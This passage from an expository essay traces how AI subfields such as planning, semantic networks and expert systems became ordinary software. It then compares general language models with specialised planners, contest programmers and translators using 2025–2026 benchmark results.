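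From the depot, the truck could drive first to the warehouse or first to the shop. If it goes to the warehouse, the easier problem needs three more steps: loading, driving to the shop and unloading. If it goes to the shop, the easier problem also needs three more: driving to the warehouse, loading and unloading. The truck doesn't need to drive back, because it still counts as being at the shop. Both options therefore score 1 + 3 = 4, although starting with the shop really takes five steps in total.

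The tie breaks after two steps. Driving the truck to the shop and then to the warehouse uses two steps and leaves three more, so the score rises to 5. Going straight to the warehouse and loading the package also uses two steps but leaves only two more, so the score stays at 4 and the search continues from there. The earlier estimate was too low but still useful. The estimate can never be too high if the planner finds the shortest solution to the easier problem, because any plan that solves the real problem also works when nothing is deleted. Finding that shortest solution can take a long time, so many planners use an approximation, which can be too high.

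In 1998 Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, and his colleagues created the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, so that different research groups could enter their planners in the same competition. One file describes the possible kinds of action, and another gives the starting facts and the goal. Any planner that reads PDDL can work on deliveries, lifts or satellites without anyone rewriting it.

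A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a formally described start to a goal. Its search method is very general, but it only produces plans, and somebody has to describe each new problem exactly. If the description omits the fact that trucks need fuel, the planner can return a plan that leaves a truck stranded. Much of the apparent intelligence of a plan comes from the person who wrote the description.

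### Planning in everyday products

Route finding is the most familiar use of these ideas. *Search and planning*, a post on the personal blog Barking Iguana, lists map apps, video games and factory robots among the things that run A*. But a national road network has millions of junctions, and even A* can be too slow for a map app when many people want directions at once. Engineers therefore often have the computer work out useful shortcuts across the map in advance. Specialists in algorithms, rather than AI researchers, did most of the work on this technique, so route finders come only partly from AI.

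Logistics software also comes partly from AI and partly from other fields. During the Gulf War of 1991, a system called DART helped American military staff schedule the movement of people and equipment. DARPA, the defence agency that had funded much American AI research, later said that DART alone had repaid its 30 years of spending on the field, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Delivery companies also depend on operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that grew out of the Second World War and was never part of AI.

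NASA has used planners both as agents and as tools. In May 1999, its Remote Agent software controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of several days. Engineers sent goals, and the software made its own plans and carried them out. A timing fault interrupted the test, but the software completed its remaining goals in a later run. From 2004, the MAPGEN planner helped staff on Earth arrange each day's activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Staff could change MAPGEN's plan and decided what to send to the rover. Both systems were narrow and used related planning methods, but only Remote Agent acted by itself.

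Video game developers never stopped using the name "AI" for the software that controls characters. In the 2005 shooting game *F.E.A.R.*, for example, enemy soldiers chose their actions with a simplified STRIPS-style planner. The name may have lasted because this software is meant to make characters seem intelligent, whereas drivers use navigation software only to reach their destination.

Planning is still an AI research field, with an annual conference and a long-running series of competitions that use PDDL, and its researchers consider their work AI. Only some of the products based on it stopped being called AI, when they reached customers who had no reason to care which field the method came from.

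### Semantic networks, frames and Cyc

Planners need someone to supply facts, and other AI researchers worked on how to store them. Gutierrez traces one approach, the semantic network, to Richard Richens, a botanist and linguist who introduced it in 1956 as an aid to machine translation. In the 1960s, Ross Quillian developed a similar idea as a model of human memory. A semantic network joins concepts with labelled links, such as "canary – is a – bird" and "bird – can – fly". A program can follow these two links and conclude that a canary can fly without being told.

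By the mid-1970s, critics had noticed that it was often unclear what a link in a network meant. William Woods examined the problem in an influential 1975 paper, *What's in a Link*. A link from "dog" to "brown", for instance, could mean that all dogs are brown, that most are, or that one particular dog is, and a program can't guess the right meaning the way a person reading the network would.

Minsky proposed a more structured alternative, called frames, in 1974. A frame describes a type of thing and can include default values. The frame for a bird might include flying as a default, and the frame for a penguin could inherit everything else about birds but replace that one value. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM, frames strongly resemble object-oriented programming, which became a standard way of organising software in industry. The column's author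 remembers learning about inheritance in AI classes rather than in programming courses. However, programmers developed the idea at around the same time, so software engineers did not simply take it from AI.

Researchers also used formal logic to make the meaning of links precise. But in the 1980s, Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque showed that the more a language can express, the more computation it can take to draw conclusions from it. Their work led to a family of deliberately limited languages called description logics. Even with these limits, systems in the 1990s could handle a few hundred concepts at most, according to *Semantic Web*, a 2024 survey by Scherp, Groener and colleagues.

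The most ambitious project of the period was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the 1980s. Most commercial AI at the time used expert systems, which applied specialists' rules in one narrow field. Lenat instead wanted to give a machine the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as the fact that water flows downhill. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, or 200 people working for a decade. After that, he expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

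Cyc never reached that point. One reason, according to the column in Communications of the ACM, is that it proved impossible to develop a single consistent store of knowledge. A private company took over the project in 1994 and still licenses it. Cyc has grown to about 30 million rules. Lenat was trying to build general AI, so his failure is evidence against one way of building it. It also suggests that a large collection of specific facts and rules doesn't become general just by growing.

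### The Semantic Web and Google's Knowledge Graph

While AI researchers worked on what facts mean, database researchers worked on how to store and retrieve them. In 1970, Edgar Codd of IBM proposed the relational model, which keeps data in tables and lets programmers request it without knowing how the computer stores it. In 1976, Peter Chen introduced diagrams of things and the relationships between them, much like semantic networks, to describe data. Companies such as Oracle turned relational databases into a huge business while the market for expert systems collapsed.

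The two lines of work came together on the web. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and his co-authors James Hendler and Ora Lassila described a "Semantic Web" in which websites would publish facts in a form that software could use. Software agents would combine facts from many sites to do things like arrange appointments. Each fact would be a simple link between two things, each with its own web address so that different sites could refer to it without confusion.

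Google launched its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Until then, search engines had mostly matched the words in a query with the words on web pages. The Knowledge Graph let Google treat a name as referring to a person or place, and show a box of facts about it. Google said at launch that the graph contained more than 3.5 billion facts about 500 million things. Google had gathered many of these from existing sources such as Wikipedia, so it avoided most of the writing of facts by hand that had slowed Cyc. Its goal was also much more modest, since it needed facts that people look up rather than common sense. Scherp and colleagues write that the term "knowledge graph" has been in wide use only since 2012, although most of the ideas behind it are decades older. Companies soon adopted the name and the technique to combine data from different departments.

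To show how software searches these graphs, the survey gives the example of someone who wants to know which radio stations play Swedish artists. Suppose the graph contains four facts.

| Thing | Link | Thing |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | comes from | Sweden |
| "Waterloo" | performed by | ABBA |
| Radio 2 | played | "Waterloo" |
| Radio 3 | played | "Hey Jude" |

The query is a chain of three facts with some of the names left blank:

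- some station played some song
- that song was performed by some artist
- that artist comes from Sweden

The software looks for names that fit all three. Only ABBA comes from Sweden, only "Waterloo" is by ABBA, and only Radio 2 played it, so the answer is Radio 2. None of the four facts gives this answer on its own, and they can come from different sources. The BBC publishes its playlists and the website MusicBrainz publishes details of musicians, and a program can combine the two sets of data if both clearly refer to the same ABBA.

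An ordinary relational database could also answer the question, by storing the four facts as rows in a table and matching the table with itself twice. The main difference is how it would treat missing facts. The graph doesn't record who performed "Hey Jude". A conventional database usually treats anything it doesn't contain as false, so it would report that Radio 3 plays no Swedish artists. The Semantic Web's standards treat the missing fact as unknown, since another website may have it. This is sensible for the web, but it means the graph can show that a station plays Swedish artists but not that it plays none.

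Knowledge graphs never entirely left AI. Scherp and colleagues classify their survey under both information systems and knowledge representation, the branch of AI that includes semantic networks. But database engineers often maintain companies' knowledge graphs, and people who see Google's fact boxes think of them as part of web search.

The agents imagined in 2001 eventually appeared in a different form. Scherp and colleagues tried a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in January 2024 and reported that it could write queries for a public knowledge graph, run them, and use the results in its replies. Their test relied partly on asking the chatbot how it did this, and chatbots often describe their own workings wrongly. Still, developers can now easily connect a language model to a knowledge graph. The general model interprets the user's request, and the graph supplies facts that somebody has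 already checked.

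## What the renaming of subfields does and does not show

Planning and knowledge graphs partly lost the AI label as they became ordinary software, while compilers never really had it. Why techniques lose the label determines whether this history supports the view that general intelligence is a collection of bounded techniques.

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the history *Machines Who Think*, is the usual source for the AI effect. She is commonly credited with the observation, reprinted in Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016), that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking". McCorduck also described an "odd paradox", in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand a system, they regard it as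 just computation.

McCorduck's sentence describes critics changing their minds about what counts as intelligence, while her paradox is about which field gets the credit. These may have different causes, because a technique can move to another field without anyone changing their view of intelligence.

### Why a technique might lose the name

One explanation for the renaming is that a program stops seeming intelligent and starts to seem like ordinary software once people can follow its steps. If so, each technique should lose the name "AI" when people come to understand it, regardless of AI funding, and techniques that even experts can't explain should keep the name.

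Another explanation is that companies and researchers call their work "AI" when the name attracts customers and grants, and call it something else when the name puts people off. If so, unrelated techniques should lose the name together in a bust and regain it together in a boom, even if nobody's understanding of them has changed. In a boom, people should also apply the name to things that barely qualify. A 1985 report by the market research firm INPUT quoted a software manager who expected people to call anything AI if it contained "a slick algorithm".

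Perhaps, also, only techniques that are useful on their own can leave AI. A company can sell a route finder without solving vision or language, so route finding can become a business with its own experts. Nobody could sell a system that handled whatever task came next, because nobody had one. AI researchers would then be left with the general problem and seem to make no progress on it, however many useful products came out of the field. As one person put it in HPCwire (2000), once people understand something, it is "spun off and becomes its own field". If so, the techniques that leave should all be narrow, and they should remain in separate fields until somebody finds a method that works for several of them.

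### Haigh's history of the name

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing at the University of Wisconsin, has traced the use of the name "AI" through several booms and busts. His evidence supports each explanation in some cases and contradicts it in others.

Money best explains why expert systems were renamed. In the 1980s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, people used "expert system" for anything that automated a complicated process with written rules. After the market collapsed, the industry sold the same basic idea as "business logic". Nobody had learned anything new about how the rules worked, since people had written them from the start.

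Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher who later helped create PDDL, had described this outcome in 1984. Opening a conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI", he imagined that funding would vanish within five years and that everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. He called this a worst case, but Haigh writes that much of it had come true by the end of the decade. The stigma lasted a long time. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *AI By Any Other Name* (2005) recalled that after the bust, the best way to kill a product was to put "AI" in its name. Vendors kept selling software to detect credit-card fraud and protect networks, but avoided the label.

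IBM never thought of its speech recognition group's work as AI, and money doesn't explain why. The group began work in the 1970s, when DARPA classed its own speech programme as AI, and continued through the AI boom of the 1980s. Its work also wasn't called AI long before the system worked well, so people can't have stopped calling it AI because it succeeded and they understood how. In 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process one sentence.

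A better explanation is that the group disagreed with AI researchers about method. Most AI researchers thought a machine needed knowledge of language and the world to make sense of speech. Fred Jelinek, who directed the IBM group, instead had a computer learn from a huge collection of text how likely each word was to follow another, and use those odds to choose between words that sounded alike. Much of the text was legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Haigh argues in an earlier column, *Conjoined Twins*, that whether work counted as AI could depend more on branding, institutions and accidents of history than on any connection with thought.

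Chess fits the AI effect much better. Programs on phones can now beat grandmasters, and most people have concluded that playing chess doesn't require intelligence. They had some reason to change their minds. Early researchers chose chess because they hoped that the techniques for playing it would also automate many other kinds of intellectual work, but they were wrong. So a critic who stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence wasn't just changing the standard because a program had met it.

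Researchers can also lose interest in what works. Bolter wrote in *Daedalus* in 1984 that industrial robots had become "too practical" to interest many AI specialists, although companies were using the specialists' research to design them. This was during a boom, when the AI name was worth money, so it supports the idea that useful parts of AI leave the field.

The spread of conferences also seems to support that idea, but researchers specialised not only because parts of AI had succeeded but also because the problems were hard and the general approaches had disappointed them. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. By the time it had fully recovered in the early 2010s, researchers were going to about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision, instead of the two general ones that had previously dominated.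 Computer vision and robotics were still far from solved. Bender points out that work on such practical problems often continues through the years when AI's larger goal is out of fashion.

Brooks had complained about this in 1991, describing "a retreat into specialized subproblems". *Intelligence without Representation*, a later look back at his paper, quotes more of the passage, in which Brooks wrote that some researchers still hoped all the pieces would one day fit together. He thought people understood human-level intelligence too poorly to divide it into the right pieces. If he was right, AI's subfields reflect what researchers found convenient to study and needn't match the parts of a mind. That weakens any argument that uses the list of subfields as a guide to what intelligence consists of.

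### XCON and the expert-systems bust

The history of names can't show whether narrow systems last, because a system can survive under a new name or fail under its old one. Expert systems offer more direct evidence, and the best known was XCON.

The computer company DEC let customers choose from a large number of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would work together. DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote XCON, which applied rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". For example, a rule might add a missing cable, and the new list of parts could then trigger another rule.

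XCON's first release had 480 rules. By 1986, it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, while Middlesex University puts the savings from XCON at $25 million.

But DEC's products kept changing, so XCON's rules had to change too. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new language for writing its successor. By 1989, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems.

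By DEC's own figures, XCON still saved much more than it cost. If each of the 59 people had cost $200,000 a year, the total would have been about $12 million, well below the claimed savings. The problem was much worse for smaller companies, because XCON's savings depended on how many orders it processed, while its upkeep depended on how often the products changed. A company with a similar range of products but a tenth of DEC's orders might save $4 million and still need most of the same staff, so it would lose money even if the system worked well.

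Many companies did give up on expert systems. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reported that a market once forecast at $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. Gill also followed up individual early systems and found that most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Systems fell out of use mainly because users didn't accept them, developers left, companies handled the move from development to maintenance badly, and priorities changed. Technical and economic problems mattered less.

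Gill's findings are a warning for anyone who wants the world to rely on thousands of narrow systems. A system can do its job and save money but still fall out of use because the only person who knew how to update it took another job. Each additional system adds to this risk, unless a supplier maintains the same system for many customers.

Companies still had to configure products after XCON's way of doing it fell out of use. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a system AT&T used to configure telephone equipment. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, so PROSE kept its product knowledge in one place, mostly as descriptions written in a description logic, a deliberately limited kind of language. The software could detect when two descriptions contradicted each other,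 and product experts could read the descriptions with a little help. For one product, hand-prepared specifications had taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, whereas PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button.

### Why databases did better

Relational databases are a useful comparison because they reached the market at about the same time as expert systems. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh notes that both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Laboratories then built impressive prototypes, and startups with close ties to universities sold the results. Haigh argues that only the databases thrived because most customers couldn't build up the skills to use expert systems well, and had to hire new experts to maintain software they had bought to automate expertise.

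Database companies and many expert-system companies sold general programs that customers filled with their own material, so the difference between them wasn't that only the database companies sold a finished product. The expert-system program was called a "shell", and it contained the software for applying rules but no rules. The original shell was EMYCIN, which researchers made by taking the medical rules out of MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections.

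A database was far easier to fill than an expert-system shell. Clerks added to it whenever they recorded a sale or a payment, which they had to do anyway. To fill a shell, someone had to interview specialists, turn what they said into rules, test the rules, and start again when the business changed. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst recalls that a good shell could easily handle hundreds of rules, but that thousands were a real challenge.

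A relational database does only one kind of work, but for airlines, hospitals and shops. That makes it much less narrow than XCON, which was useless outside DEC. The success of relational databases shows that software with a limited function can last for decades when thousands of customers share the cost of maintaining it. General AI models have the same advantage, since their developers spread the cost over an even wider range of uses.

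### Six subfields and their products

Expert systems didn't entirely disappear. In 2005, Dr. Dobb's Journal found that government, industry and universities had widely adopted CLIPS, a free tool for building them. People now call a shell a "rules engine", and banks and insurers use these engines to decide which applications need a closer look. Products of several other subfields also survive under different names.

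| Name within AI | Later name | Does the specialised product survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Business logic, business rules | Yes, usually inside larger programs |
| Heuristic search for paths | Route planning | Yes, in map apps and games |
| Semantic networks | Knowledge graphs | Yes, in search engines and company data systems |
| Theorem proving | Formal verification | Yes, for checking chip designs, software and proofs |
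| Speech understanding | Dictation, voice recognition | Yes, but neural networks have replaced the older methods |
| Pattern recognition | Character recognition, document scanning | Yes, but mostly with neural networks |

The old methods have lasted best where people can define a correct answer exactly, as they can for the shortest route or a valid logical proof. Nobody can define exactly what makes a sound the word "seven" or a pen stroke the figure 7. Speech and handwriting recognition products have survived, but engineers have replaced the methods they use.

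The table makes narrow systems look more durable than they are, because a subfield needs a surviving product to get a new name. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a celebrated program from about 1971, answered questions in English about simulated coloured blocks. Researchers hoped its techniques would lead to more general language systems, but they didn't, and Winograd later admitted that the program had never worked reliably even with blocks. SHRDLU has no row in the table because it left no surviving product under any name.

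### Separate fields start to share a method

Since about 2012, subfields that had grown apart have come back together. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a competition to identify objects in photographs. It easily beat programs whose designers had spent years refining specialised algorithms.

In 2009, Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft to apply neural networks to speech recognition. Within months, he and two graduate students had matched a system that one of the world's largest companies had spent more than a decade developing. Neural networks then became the dominant approach to translation. Researchers developed the "attention" technique for translation to let a network give more weight to the relevant part of a sentence, and it later became central to language models.

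Parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, once seemed an essential component of language systems and had its own experts and tests. Researchers used to illustrate its difficulty with "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". "Flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun phrase in the second, and a parser can't tell which without some hint that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. In the 1970s, researchers thought people would have to supply such knowledge by hand. By about 1992, programs that learned from large collections of text were replacing handwritten rules, and in the 2010s researchers built parsers from neural networks. Translation systems that learned directly from sentences paired with their translations then stopped needing a separate parser.

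Subfields can use the same method and still build separate systems. AlexNet could label photographs but couldn't transcribe speech, and for several years companies still trained a separate network for each job. Language models later combined many of these jobs in one system.

The name "AI" came back more slowly than neural networks spread. Until recently, Haigh writes, people were more likely to promote neural networks as "machine learning", "deep learning" or "big data" than as AI. When Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, few were interested. In the 2020s, investors' enthusiasm made the name valuable again. The forum post *Criticism of AI hypes* quotes Haigh as noting that Nvidia, which makes the processors that most AI models run on, became the most valuable company in the world in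 June 2024. Firms in many industries were talking up their investments in AI.

Money therefore explains the timing of the name's return better than understanding does. Neural networks were also hard to explain in the 1990s, when banks were already using them to read cheques, but people outside universities didn't call them AI. The idea that only separate parts can leave also fits the name's return, since it implies that fields will come back together once one method serves several of them. But if the general problem had stayed within AI, as this idea also implies, the breakthrough should have come from people who still called their work AI. It came largely from people who had spent years working under other names because the leading AI researchers had rejected their approach.

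### What follows about general intelligence

Someone looking back in 2012 could fairly have said that every successful AI product so far had been narrow. Let N stand for that observation. Let B be the hypothesis that general ability is only ever a bundle of separate techniques, and L the hypothesis that one system can learn many kinds of task, but only with more data and computing power than anyone yet had. Bayes' rule shows how N should change the odds between them:

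P(B | N) / P(L | N) = [P(N | B) / P(N | L)] × [P(B) / P(L)].

N is almost certain whether B or L is true. If B is true, there is nothing else to succeed, and if L is true, nobody could have built the general system yet. The fraction in the first bracket is therefore close to 1, and N barely changes the odds. A person who thought B and L equally likely before studying the history of AI should have still thought so afterwards.

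Failed attempts at generality are better evidence for B than narrow successes are. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver gave disappointing results when they applied it to new kinds of problem, and Cyc never acquired common sense by reading. But these were failures of particular methods, and the history of neural networks shows that such failures can be very misleading. Researchers were building neural networks in the 1950s. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook covered them in two sentences, saying that no attempt to build learning programs from random networks had succeeded. The approach Rich dismissed became the basis of language models once developers had far more data, faster computers and better training methods.

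The record does support the more modest claim that bounded techniques can be extremely valuable, and that some last for decades with little change, as A* has in route planning. People were right to build them, and general models do not make their results any less correct.

The history of AI subfields gives much less reason to expect that narrow systems will keep their place, because until recently they did not compete with general systems. XCON, which configured computers, had to outperform clerks and a conventional program that didn't work, but a narrow system doing that job today also has to outperform a general model that can read the parts catalogue.

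## Whether general models beat specialised systems at their own tasks

Planning allows an unusually fair comparison between general models and specialised software. Both can start from the same formal description of the possible actions, the starting facts and the goal, and another program can check whether the plan works. Until recently, the specialised software did much better. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine language models on 93 problems, such as stacking blocks and mixing drinks. The two best models solved 63.4% of them, while Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all but two. Even in the plans that were easiest to follow, which OpenAI's o1 wrote, a robot could have carried out only about 73% of the steps.

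### The planning contest

Newer language models have caught up with specialised planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested them on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. It used new problems because published ones might have been in the models' training data. Many were also much larger than those in earlier tests of language models. Some had hundreds of blocks, whereas one popular earlier test used at most five.

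Each model received the two files that describe a problem in PDDL, the planning competitions' shared language, along with worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and couldn't run code or use other software. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. A checking program tested the models' plans, and any plan that reached the goal counted, regardless of length.

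Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, while the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, compared with 20 for GPT-4.1 and none for GPT-3.5.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
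| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary rovers) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats a short routine many times. Without them, Scorpion Maidu would have won by 181 problems to 156. Gemini solved about half as many Rovers problems as Scorpion Maidu. It also lost clearly in Miconic and in Sokoban, where one bad push can trap a box permanently. Corrêa and his co-authors tested two other planners as well. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners was best in each domain could have solved 253 problems,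 eight more than Gemini.

The scrambled version replaced every name with a random string, which removed any hints that words like "truck" or "drive" gave about how things work. This made no difference to a classical planner, which never uses the meanings of names. Gemini's total fell from 245 to 231 and GPT-5's from 205 to 152. Meaningful names therefore help language models, but Gemini, the best of them, did nearly as well without them.

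Memory of similar problems from training is unlikely to explain most of Gemini's success. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the scrambled domains from their structure, for instance identifying a grid with objects to push as Sokoban. But its score fell by seven problems in total across those four domains, and also by seven across the four it didn't recognise.

Each planner in this contest accepts any problem written in PDDL, so none was specialised for a single domain. A short program written just for Blocksworld could solve every problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. Gemini often used this method, so some of its advantage may come from finding a simple trick that a planner's search doesn't look for. The Blocksworld program would have beaten both Gemini and the planners.

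Classical planners also need far less computing power and memory. They ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas one of the language models, DeepSeek-R1, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Planners are also much better at finding the shortest possible plan, because some of them can guarantee that no shorter one exists, which a language model that simply writes out a plan can't do. This matters in work such as haulage, where every extra kilometre costs money.

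The contest supplied PDDL files that were already written, so it left out the part of the job where general models have their biggest advantage, which is turning an informal problem into a formal description. In an ordinary business, the problem arrives as emails, a spreadsheet and a customer's phone call, and a classical planner can't start until someone formalises them.

### Competitive programming

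General and specialised models have also competed at programming contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives secondary-school students six difficult problems worth 600 points in total and allows up to 50 submissions per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised system that OpenAI built for the 2024 contest with OpenAI's next general model.

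The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from OpenAI's general model o1. Engineers trained it further on programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs and ran them on 256 test inputs. It grouped programs whose outputs matched on every input, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from the best ones. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156.

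OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model without any of this machinery. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On CodeForces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o3 reached a rating of 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi. During training, o3 had learned some of what the engineers had built by hand, and it often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

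The specialised version of o1 and the general-purpose o3 came from different generations, so the result resembles Sutton's bitter lesson but isn't a clean test of it. OpenAI had trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning than o1. Specialisation greatly improved o1, raising its CodeForces rating from 1673 to 2214. The result therefore shows that a specialised system can become obsolete within months, even if it was the best available when its developers finished it.

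More recently, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, adapted NVIDIA's Nemotron models to programming contests. A version built for the 2026 Olympiad scored 535.4 points on that year's problems, beating the best human score of 498.27. It had the same time and submission limits as the students, although the organisers didn't supervise the run. The researchers reported no general model's score on the 2026 problems, so the result doesn't show whether a general model would have done as well.

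The tests on the 2025 problems are more useful here because they include several general models. Each score is the average share of available points a model earned with one attempt.

| Model | Trained specially for contests? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | No | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | Yes | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | No | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | Yes | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 55.3% |
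| GLM 5.2 | No | 66.0% |

Special training made the small Nano model better at contest problems than the ordinary Ultra model, which uses about 18 times as many parameters for each word it writes. Anyone who only wants to solve such problems can therefore use much less computation. But Ultra gained much less from special training than Nano did, though it also received less, and two general models from other companies beat the specially trained versions of both.

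The small specialist also got much of its skill from a general model. It learned mostly from 1.2 million worked solutions generated by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which still scored higher than the specialist. A specialist of this kind reproduces part of a general model's ability at lower cost, so it could hardly have existed without the general model.

The procedure for using a model can matter as much as specialised training. Ficek and his colleagues had their models submit ten programs at a time and use the scores to write better ones. After five rounds, Nano-CC's 2025 score had risen from 291 to 468 points, enough for a gold medal. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already reached gold on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. They specialised only the software around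 the model, which sorted and ranked large numbers of its answers.

### Translation

Translation was Drexler's main example of a service that a separate system could provide, and for decades separate systems did provide it. Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has many systems translate the same texts. General models did very well in the 2025 human evaluation. According to Lingohub, which sells translation software, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs evaluated.

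By late 2026, specialised translators had become competitive again, but most of the new ones are general language models trained further on translation. Three companies compared their own translators with general models.

| Specialised system | Its score | General models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Hy-MT3, largest version | 88.5 out of 100 | Qwen3.8-Max without reasoning 88.0; GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning 92.1 |
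| Alibaba's Lumen | 4.60 out of 5 | GPT-5.5 4.63; Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.59 |
| Cohere's North Small Translate | 83.6 out of 100 | Mistral Large 3 81.6; Command A+ 76.5 |

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent, makes a strong case that a specialised translation model can do well with much less computation. "Reasoning" in the table means that a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which usually improves a translation but takes much more computation. Without reasoning, Tencent's specialised model scored slightly higher than general models that used more than 30 times as much computation per text. Most of the large general models overtook it when they reasoned. Even without reasoning, the largest general models did better on texts that required a lot of background knowledge, where Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.3 and Tencent's model scored 88.9. Tencent says this is because larger models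 have more room to store facts about the world.

AI judges gave these scores, and the choice of judge can affect the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning turned on, had the highest average score, and it was also one of Tencent's two judges. When a different model judged, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, and Tencent's specialist was less than two points behind.

Alibaba's result has a similar problem. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same AI model to score Lumen's practice translations during training and to grade the final translations, so Lumen may have learned to produce translations that this model scores highly. A different automatic judge, described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), also ranked Lumen near the top, along with GPT-5.5, which gives the result some separate support. Matching GPT-5.5 would be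 impressive for a model with only 14 billion parameters.

Cohere's test isolates the effect of specialisation best, because the specialised North Small Translate and the general model Command A+ share the same foundation. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that the specialised model scored about seven points higher than Command A+. They compared it only with models of under a trillion parameters, which left out many of the strongest general models. The paper discloses that Kocmi helps organise the WMT contest. The commercial translator DeepL did slightly better than Cohere's system on an older set of texts, scored with a different automatic metric.

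Specialised systems do best when a customer has unusual requirements. Text in a video game contains codes that mark where to insert a player's name or change a colour, and a translation that damages one can break the game. Tencent trained its model on text from games and tested it with the team behind the game *Honor of Kings*. Human evaluators found mistakes in game terms in 0.08% of its translations, compared with 0.54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A paper in the proceedings of the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026) also found that ModernMT, a translation system that adapts to earlier translations in the same field, kept an overall lead over Gemini Pro, although Gemini did better in 6 of 14 languages.

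Older translation products have done worse. In Tencent's tests, Microsoft Translator averaged 71.1, well below the leading general models and also below Tencent's smallest specialised model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. Most of the specialised systems that now compete with general models were built from general models.

### When a specialist pays for itself

A specialised system that translates no better than a general one may still be worth building if it is cheaper to run. Let F be the cost of building the specialist, and let c_g and c_s be the costs of handling one document with the general model and with the specialist. The specialist pays for itself after

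N = F / (c_g − c_s)

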